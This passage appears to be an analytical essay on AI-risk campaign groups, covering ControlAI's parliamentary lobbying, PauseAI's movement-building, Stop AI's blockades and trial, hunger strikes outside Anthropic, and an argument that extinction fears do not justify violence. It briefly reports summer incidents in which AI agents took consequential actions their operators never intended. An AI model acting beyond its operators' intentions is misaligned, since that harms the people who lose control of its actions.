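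Paid advertising gives a campaign more control over its words and lets it vary them by audience. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, began in 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign with different messages for different political audiences. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the Tea Party movement and has run campaigns for several Republican members of Congress, so he knows Republican audiences well. The group also runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI.

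Tailored messages can be honest. A campaigner who fears both unemployment and extinction does not deceive anyone by talking to one audience about unemployment. The objection about candour applies when an advertisement leaves out the speaker's main reason for concern, and people who see both versions of the message may then trust neither. The Alliance first backed moderate measures, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China, but in November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to freeze new AI models.

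Funding journalism is more delicate than buying advertisements, because readers expect reporters to be independent. Transformer's guide to the protest groups, for example, describes a demand inspired by one of Transformer's backers, the Future of Life Institute, and ControlAI's criticism of the other, Coefficient Giving. The guide discloses both links beside the relevant passages, so readers can allow for them. They still can't know which stories editors never commissioned, or whether the hope of another grant made the coverage less critical. The two funders favour different strategies, which offers some protection against coverage that promotes only one. But both want the public to take the danger seriously, and a company that dislikes the coverage can point to its funders.

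### What the signatories did

PauseAI objects that lawmakers can accept the argument and still not act, because persuasion alone puts no pressure on them. ControlAI answers by pointing to what its British supporters have done.

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer quoted an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* to anyone who thought people could simply pull the plug. In the second, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), another speaker insisted on being "no Luddite" and congratulated the government on a scheme to bring AI experts into public services before turning to the "huge risks" of superintelligence. Members evidently felt able to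 raise extinction while remaining enthusiastic about ordinary AI.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a further push through ControlAI.

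Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, restrict work on precursor technologies, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. Because their letter backed a ban, it is much better evidence of conviction than the original statement.

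The government declined, saying it did not think the bill was the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Pinsent Masons notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, who was due to open the first Commons chamber debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, was still asking for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

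Persuaded lawmakers have used most of the tools open to members without ministerial office, so PauseAI's objection is wrong if it means that they do nothing. The objection is much stronger as a claim about governments. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings on AI policy with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who can raise an issue but have little power to decide it, although it did brief the prime minister's office.

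Ministers did become more alarmed during the autumn, but other causes explain this better. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that they should see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he was relying on a letter in which the government's own AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. This looks like a success for the inside strategy, helped by the summer's incidents.

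The incidents can't explain ControlAI's earlier results, since more than 100 politicians had signed before the end of 2025. When the incidents came, supporters already knew the argument and had a bill ready within weeks. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) recommends the same preparation in the United States, where a serious enough incident might suddenly make Congress willing to pass something ambitious. The post mentions ControlAI's draft and MIRI's proposed treaty as candidates.

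Credit is harder to assign in Canada. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where the witnesses included its own staff, MIRI's Malo Bourgon, and Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. But *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* describes another organisation as the first civil society group to do this work there, and ControlAI as a more recent arrival. Bengio and Hinton were also talking to Canadian officials.

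The British precedents also suggest that briefings need public support. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and won a binding climate law in three and a half years. lgonza and a co-author are enthusiastic about direct briefings, but they acknowledge that the campaigns in their comparison that changed the law or the constitution had also built grassroots strength. ControlAI has started to build it too. Amadori, a member of its staff, has invited Americans to join local volunteer groups that will raise awareness and brief their own representatives in Congress.

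## The case for a lawful mass movement

PauseAI doesn't object to ControlAI's briefings, but it thinks a legislator can be fully convinced by one and still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, make this argument most fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from the summer of 2026. In their example, a ControlAI adviser gives a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. The member mostly believes it, but acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever written to her about AI. She goes back to the subjects they do write about. If constituents had been contacting her about AI for six months, and seemed likely to remember the issue at the next election, she could have acted on the same briefing and defended her decision to colleagues.

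Some evidence supports this story. At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. An MP's staff told an Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. But ControlAI's supporters at Westminster, mostly backbenchers and peers, acted without a mass campaign behind them, so the argument applies better to ministers.

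A sympathetic reader raised the harder case of the American government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public had demanded. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly. A lasting international halt would constrain both a powerful industry and the government's own pursuit of supremacy, and he thought even sympathetic policymakers would not attempt one without pressure to counter those interests.

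Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, made a different case in 2023. She argued that people worried about AI had hardly tried outside pressure, so even bland advocacy could widen the range of opinions officials would consider. She also thought the companies were behaving recklessly, and that people worried about AI were wrong to treat them as going about legitimate business and to see their own requests as an onerous favour. Her first point is somewhat weaker now that heads of AI companies are calling for a slowdown themselves.

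### What PauseAI offers to supply

A pause, on da Rui and Fournes's account, has five conditions:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty;
2. agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework ready for use;
5. the capacity to turn a trigger event into political action.

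PauseAI claims to supply the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a trigger event. It leaves the rest mainly to experts and policy organisations.

PauseAI's weakest claim is that it can supply political will in major powers. It has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. One reader who admired the strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones. An Australian volunteer answered that countries outside the rivalry could propose terms that neither Washington nor Beijing would see as surrender. Such proposals might help start negotiations, but they would not make either government sign.

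PauseAI explains how it fits in with other groups using a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate. Reformers, such as ControlAI and MIRI, work on policy inside institutions. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents, the role PauseAI wants, organise the citizens. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic and not a law, which is about right. It gives groups a reason to tolerate one another, but it isn't evidence that a movement with all four roles will win.

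The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI expects its ordinary supporters to show the last three and its experienced volunteers, who meet politicians in person, to supply most of the worthiness. On this view, a march lets politicians see how many supporters the group has, and disruption would only undermine that by making the group look like rebels. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a call to demonstrate in seven places in October 2023, said that money could not replace turning up. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* adds that protests bring in recruits and that even small ones get good press coverage while the subject is new.

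Protests and mass emails can be weak signals of public concern. A politician who counts the crowd at a protest may conclude that few people care. PauseAI's emailing tool, Activoice, lets supporters contact a representative in under a minute, which increases the number of messages but shows little commitment. The post itself says that representatives respect constituents who take time over a letter.

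The demand for a pause is deliberately simple. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared, but that nobody can rally a movement behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Stop the AI Race, a newer American group, makes the even narrower demand that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. In *Stop AI march*, Sloan describes joining one of the group's marches largely because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

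### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI can't afford to hire enough staff to build a large membership, so it asks each organiser to train others, a method that Ella Baker used in the American civil rights movement. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new local group's first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps with flyers and online publicity. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter makes sure the group could continue if its leader left.

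Da Rui and Fournes support this with research on recruitment. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, and found that nearly all of them already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and previous experience of organising. Damon Centola, who studies how behaviour spreads, similarly found that people usually need encouragement from several trusted contacts before they do something demanding or controversial.

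The organisation is meant to be ready before a trigger event, when far more people may want to join than it could recruit in an ordinary year. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) describes two ways it could succeed. In one, an AI disaster frightens the country and a million people march through Westminster. In the other, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each MP's constituency, lobby as persistently as the American sugar industry. At the time, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably came when asked. Miller, an organiser, guessed that the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society was about 20% with existing funds, or 50% with ten staff.

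The plan combines trust between people, which builds slowly, with trigger events, which bring in crowds of strangers within days. PauseAI needs enough trained organisers to receive them, but it says newcomers already arrive faster than it can take them in.

### Money and results

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had national groups in more than 15 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. According to Fournes, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, roughly 85 times PauseAI's yearly average. PauseAI had money only until October 2026. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to add regional organisers, senior lobbyists and paid campaigns.

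For a group of this size, the results are respectable. Eight MEPs attended the conference in Brussels. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and the French one has over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a couple of months after the letter it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the only evidence is the order of events. Other efforts achieved less. Two MPs and one peer came when PauseAI UK showed a documentary in Parliament.

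PauseAI US raises its own money and cooperates with the other groups only informally. One of its three employees says its main work is getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Elmore also tells people publicly that it is wrong to work for AI companies. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, one reader complained that her posts had personally attacked the commenter and others. The commenter would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI while it kept the shared name and did not accurately describe how closely the two were linked at the start. Another reader looked through the posts and thought it useful that someone confronts company staff. When readers asked why the organisations had separated, da Rui left the answer to Fournes. The legal separation probably does little for their reputations, since most outsiders will see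 them as one organisation.

### Counting the marchers

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated a peak of 300 people and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted a group of 100 at the opening rally, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled "thousands". The march seems to have drawn about 300 people, perhaps half of them through PauseAI.

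PauseAI UK said that its protests were doubling in size about every seven months. A critic replied that turnout, counting only people who wanted a pause, was roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, so it had grown, but not obviously exponentially. Miller agreed that nobody should take the exact rate seriously and said turnout depended heavily on how much work the organisers put in.

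American crowds were smaller. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the speakers, about 150 people joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in spring 2026. Most already seemed to think AI would probably kill everyone. The London march drew a broader crowd. Many of the marchers Transformer interviewed there were worried about art, water or jobs and hadn't followed that week's AI news.

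The trigger event was Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). The group's first protest, in 2023, had consisted of two men outside Google DeepMind. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who had put an astrophysics degree on hold, helped organise an emergency protest.

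A broader coalition tried to use the same moment in the United States. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched Irreplaceable, which called a walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI. The page compares the walkout to the 1982 nuclear freeze rally, which it says brought a million people to Central Park. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco, and rallies across 50 cities and campuses. If every site had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200. Turnout may have been much higher elsewhere, but one would expect an AI protest to do well in San Francisco.

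Results in Europe varied. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reports around 1,000 at PauseAI's rally on 21 November. That figure deserves less confidence than the February estimate because it comes from a short item on a trade website that names neither the city nor who counted the crowd. If the figure is correct, the crowd more than tripled in nine months, which is faster than the seven-month doubling. Even if its crowds doubled every seven months, a group that draws 1,000 today would need almost six more years to reach a million.

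The London march on 5 December is easier to establish, but it was a different kind of event. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), a sympathetic report from the scene, puts the turnout in the hundreds, as Mills does. Thirty-five marchers travelled by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre. The invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, mentions surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage but not extinction, so the turnout can't be counted as support for a pause. On the same day, PauseAI's Swedish group gathered several hundred people in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

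### PauseAI's own list of dangers

Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail, each with a safeguard. The best safeguards protect against drift, in which the movement grows but loses its purpose or is captured by other political actors. Every chapter accepts a charter and a code of conduct, refers important press requests upwards, and uses the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. This gives the central organisation real power over a chapter that changes its message, although it did not yet control all the chapters' websites and social media accounts. The licence does not bind PauseAI US or partners at a joint march.

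The February march showed how much a protest's message matters. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* says the march felt mostly about bad billionaires, and the writer expected to regret attending if journalists covered it that way. Another marcher complained that a PauseAI speaker never mentioned existential risk, though Transformer reported that the group's leaders did. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the closing assembly, people worried about present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord". The same marcher did not remember this, and said that tables of about eight people had listed their worries and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand.

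A second danger is that the public will see PauseAI as an enemy of technology. The remedy is a positive message and distance from general anti-AI feeling, which is hard to combine with joint marches. PauseAI could hold more marches of its own. These would draw smaller crowds, though the November rally suggests that the difference may be shrinking.

PauseAI asks only for a binding treaty, never a unilateral halt, in response to the objection that the West would pause while China won. The wording of this demand answers the objection, but the safeguard also requires a presence in Asia, which PauseAI has yet to build.

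To address the worry about violence, PauseAI relies on a strict nonviolence rule and a promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. This can limit the damage to its reputation if PauseAI acts quickly, but it can't restrain people who never joined. The last worry is that PauseAI might take money from better projects. The post says this is hard to observe and proposes indirect checks, such as whether costs rise as the group grows. At about $200,000 a year, the danger is small, and the checks would matter only if large donors began funding it.

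### Why so few people come

Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) asks in its headline why fear of AI leads so few people to protest in the streets. Its subject, Benjamin Schmidt, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign for PauseAI in Germany. Years earlier, he thought a superior machine was possible but assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build one they couldn't control, and that others would deal with it if somebody did. Many worried people probably reason this way, and one more marcher makes so little difference that staying home is easy to justify.

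Low salience must explain part of it too, but the San Francisco speaker noticed that, for all the flyers and promotion, virtually everyone at the march knew somebody else who was going. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* compares recruiting marchers to getting people to see your band at a local bar. *You should come to the AI protest* promised readers a fully legal march with a police escort, and also told them that "all of your coolest friends will be there". This fits McAdam's finding that belief alone did not separate those who went to Mississippi from those who withdrew. It also means polls showing wide concern are a poor guide to turnout, because most of the worried majority don't know any organisers.

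Reputation may also matter. The reader who raised the Fable ban pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people who favour a slowdown dislike being associated with PauseAI. Fournes blamed PauseAI's smaller reach and budget, and said that Bengio and others kept their distance to protect a middle position. These explanations could both be true. But PauseAI's reputation can't easily explain why only two dozen people came to OpenAI's door in October. Other groups organised that event, and their partners included some of the best-known campaign groups in the country.

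September is the best test so far of PauseAI's theory about trigger events. Tens of thousands signed up, and about two months later perhaps 1,000 came to a rally. Some loss was inevitable because a rally takes much more time than signing up, but if at least 20,000 signed up, at most one in twenty seems to have attended. Concern rose almost at once, but the network that brings people to rallies did not grow nearly as fast.

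Small marches are a serious problem for the plan to eventually bring a million people to Westminster, but they matter less for the plan to have volunteers lobby their own MPs. Twenty volunteers in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would be 13,000 people. That is far more than the hundred or so reliable helpers PauseAI UK had in early 2026, but fewer than the number who signed up in September, if even a modest reading of "tens of thousands" is right. Where hardly anyone writes to politicians about AI, a few letters can have a large effect. In Tasmania, one letter from a volunteer persuaded an MP to offer a meeting.

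## The case for civil disobedience, and the line at violence

PauseAI's plan depends on large crowds, which it has rarely had. Stop AI's members think far fewer people can force the subject on the public by breaking the law openly and accepting the punishment. In its written proposal, Stop AI also goes beyond a pause and asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, to prevent human extinction, mass job loss and other harms.

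### Why break the law

Much of the case for civil disobedience is that other methods may be too slow. Winning over a majority, electing sympathetic legislators and negotiating a treaty could take many years, and people who expect superintelligence soon doubt that they have that long. Stop AI claims on its website that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate, according to Morgan (2026), who interviewed the group's organisers for UnHerd. Guido Reichstadter, its co-founder, told Morgan he wanted "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back" and wasn't trying to reach everybody.

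Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, argues that a disruptive protest needn't be popular. Bystanders who support the cause but can't stand the methods have still been reminded of the cause and approved of it. The few who admire the methods are the most likely to join and take risks themselves. The group then keeps growing if the authorities ignore it and wins sympathy if they overreact. Eventually it should be strong enough to force changes that elections would not bring in time.

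The theory fails if people who dislike a protest also come to dislike its cause, and experiments can test whether this happens. The theory also predicts growth, but Stop AI grew slowly. About 20 people came to its press conference when one of its members went on trial in 2026, two years after the group began.

Activists also value sacrifice as a sign of sincerity. If someone warns that AI may kill everyone but does nothing more drastic than write a blog post, people may suspect that they don't quite believe it. Pho (2026) describes this gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. Going to jail or refusing food is hard to fake, but it shows only that activists mean what they say, since people have also made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

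### The blockade and the jury

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, officers told them that they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

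One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties who had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons. She faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm.

The necessity defence is hard to establish. In California, defendants have to show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one they were avoiding. They must also show that they believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person would have believed the same, and that they did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence for it.

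Stop AI hoped the trial would become a hearing on AI itself. The danger of superintelligence is normally irrelevant to whether somebody trespassed, but a necessity defence makes it part of the case. The group announced that a jury of "normal people" would consider the extinction threat for the first time in history. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco event and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

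The hardest parts of the test for a protester are showing that there was no legal alternative and that the crime would prevent the harm. Even if AI is as dangerous as Kaufmyn believes, a padlock on one company's door does not make anyone safer that day. Its effect depends on what voters and politicians do afterwards, and protesters can also approach them lawfully. A federal appeals court reasoned along these lines in 1991, when it refused the defence to protesters who break a law they aren't protesting against, such as a trespass law. That ruling didn't bind California's state courts, but it shows the difficulty Kaufmyn faced.

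Protesters who succeed with the necessity defence tend to have a more direct link between breaking the law and preventing harm, or a generous judge. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* describes three people who had parked their cars to shield a march in Minneapolis. The judge acquitted them because breaking the law had directly prevented harm to the marchers and they had no legal alternative. In Massachusetts, activists who had occupied the lobby of the weapons maker L3Harris were also cleared, which World BEYOND War celebrated in *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking*. Their case looks more like Kaufmyn's, but they were unusually lucky. According to an article in Common Dreams, the judge had reduced the charges to civil offences and allowed them to argue necessity.

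On 9 June 2026, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, Kaufmyn had not really denied what she did, and the jury did not accept that her fear of AI justified breaking the law. The offer of the sidewalk can't have helped her, since it gave her a legal alternative a few feet away.

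Another case suggests that judges may be reluctant to allow any discussion of extinction risk from AI in court. In April 2026, the judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI told lawyers that an AI expert could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios before the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days, of which she had to serve about half. She began her term on 14 August and was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) quotes her as saying she was "not the one that should be in jail". In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights research group and noted that supporters were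 calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

So the trial failed to put the risk before a jury, but the punishment did bring publicity. Gazetteer SF had been the only news outlet at the press conference when the trial opened. Two months after the verdict, news sites in Britain, Israel and the Arab world were reporting on Kaufmyn and why she had blocked the door. A week in jail is a modest sacrifice for that coverage, though much of the interest came from her being the first and being 69, advantages that later defendants will not have.

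### Later occupations and arrests

Other protesters have used the tactic for other reasons. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested 13 of them after two hours. According to Khan, the students' complaints were about jobs, water use, political influence and large technology companies.

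Protesters focused on extinction again on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. According to Pho (2026), *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, they wanted to remind the public that the company had talked about the end of the world on its way to a lucrative listing. By half past two, police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Officers then lined up across the entrance while Stop AI members kept walking around the building with signs.

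The crowd was several times larger than the one at Kaufmyn's press conference, which somewhat supports Hallam's prediction of growth. But AI risk had been constantly in the news during the preceding autumn. Most of the demonstrators had also left before the arrests, so many people seem willing to stand near a blockade without joining it.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike on a public sidewalk is not strictly civil disobedience, because it needn't break any law, but activists use it for much the same reasons. Reichstadter fasted for two weeks in Miami in 2022 to draw attention to climate change. In August 2025 he left Stop AI amid internal disputes, and on 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to AI development. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former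 AI safety researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither company responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, saying his body was beginning to shut down. In 2026 he went on hunger strike again, at San Francisco City Hall instead of a company's offices.

Elliot Callender, 22, began the latest hunger strike outside Anthropic four days after the blockade, almost certainly on 23 November. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, put him on his fifth day on 27 November and traced his daily updates back to the 23rd. A photograph taken on 30 November shows him on day eight, which fits that date. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, put him on his third day on 27 November,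 which would mean a start on the 25th, but the "third day" reports seem to rely on an update he had posted two days before they appeared. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

Callender's main demand is that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike:

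- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement at home.
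- He decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
- Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

The warning label is a shrewd demand. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, so Callender is asking it to tell its customers the same thing. Refusing to add a label is harder to defend than refusing to shut down the business. The longer list of demands weakens the effect, because a passer-by who has to be told about theories of agency may conclude that the protest has no clear aim.

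A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several people shared what Davis calls a Thanksgiving "non-meal" in solidarity. If Anthropic adopted the warning, Callender intended to make the same demand of OpenAI.

### Objections from within the field

People who share the activists' fears object that such protests alienate potential allies inside the companies. An engineer who arrives to find the door chained, or a hunger striker accusing the company of recklessness, may well become defensive. The activists reply that worried employees are the people such a protest might move. Reichstadter addressed his appeal to Anthropic's "management, directors and employees". Both sides are mostly guessing, since employees seldom say publicly what they think of the protesters.

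Another objection is that these tactics are coercive. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which is different from coercing the majority. A padlock that the police remove the same day is mainly an appeal, but a blockade big enough to shut a company for months would be coercive and would let a few hundred people decide something that affects everyone. The activists answer that the companies are already deciding for everyone. At the press conference, David Krueger of Evitable said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and expected people to lie down and take it.

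That answer works fairly well against the companies, which never asked the public's permission. It is less convincing as a general principle, because opponents of vaccines or nuclear power could say the same just as sincerely. Hunger strikes raise the problem in another form. Callender said a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic", so he evidently means to apply pressure as well as to persuade. His health limits make the threat milder and presumably less effective. A company that gave in to one hunger striker would also have to worry about the next, who might want the opposite.

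The most serious worry is that a group with an apocalyptic message and confrontational tactics will attract people in distress, or make their distress worse. The best-known case is Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder. Friends told reporters that he was under great stress and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. After he disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to act with care and to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

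One case can't show how common the problem is. It also isn't clear that lawbreaking is to blame, since a book or a podcast can terrify someone, and Reichstadter had met Kirchner through PauseAI, which is strictly lawful. But an organisation that asks people to risk arrest selects for those prepared to go furthest, and a group as small as Stop AI has few ways to notice when one of them is in trouble.

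Stop AI has changed in response. Members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring it in what they call "regenerative culture", which means looking after one another as well as campaigning. It has also broadened its message to include surveillance, autonomous weapons and jobs. Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who became its leader in autumn 2025, thinks people "just kind of shut down" when they are too scared. The group's central demand has not changed. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) quotes Hall describing Stop AI as a nonviolent group that wants a permanent global ban.

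### The break with Sam Kirchner

Kirchner objected to the softer message. According to Hall, he stormed out of a planning meeting in November 2025, came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when he was refused. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised. Stop AI expelled him, and he then disappeared and missed a court date.

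A member of Stop AI called the police to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Some journalists reported death threats, but Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI stressed that it had no affiliation with Kirchner or his organisation. At a year-end vigil outside City Hall, Stop AI's members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies, and one speaker called those lives "sacred and important too". Kaufmyn later used the livestream of her press conference to ask Kirchner to get in touch.

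Stop AI put the safety of OpenAI's staff ahead of loyalty and its own reputation when it reported one of its founders. Some other opponents of AI have not rejected violence as clearly.

### Why a high estimate of extinction does not justify violence

A high estimate of extinction risk does not by itself justify violence. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% would still need good reason to believe that an attack would lower it, and that nothing less harmful would work as well. Critics overlook this when they say that anyone who truly expected extinction would turn to violence, so campaigners must be either insincere or dangerous.

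An attack would probably not lower the risk, and might raise it. Several companies in more than one country are building these systems, and the research, the hardware and the investors would survive an assault on one executive or office. The company would gain public sympathy and a good excuse for secrecy. Officials who had been willing to hear about extinction would start to treat the subject as a police matter. Campaigners want a treaty, which only governments can make, and governments are unlikely to negotiate one at the urging of a movement they regard as a security threat.

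The moral objections hold even for someone who disputes these predictions. Violence would certainly injure the victim, while its benefit to humanity depends on a long chain of guesses. The victims would have a right not to be attacked, and some of them are trying to make the technology safer. Many people in the past were also sure that catastrophe was coming and were wrong. A rule that allowed anyone with such a belief to use force on their own judgement would be terrible for everyone, including those who happened to be right.

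The necessity defence requires an emergency, no lawful alternative and a harm smaller than the one avoided. These conditions are also a useful moral test. Kaufmyn could not convince a jury that her fear excused using a padlock. An assault would do far more harm, and there are still lawful alternatives, since legislators are introducing bills on superintelligence and researchers can resign and be heard.

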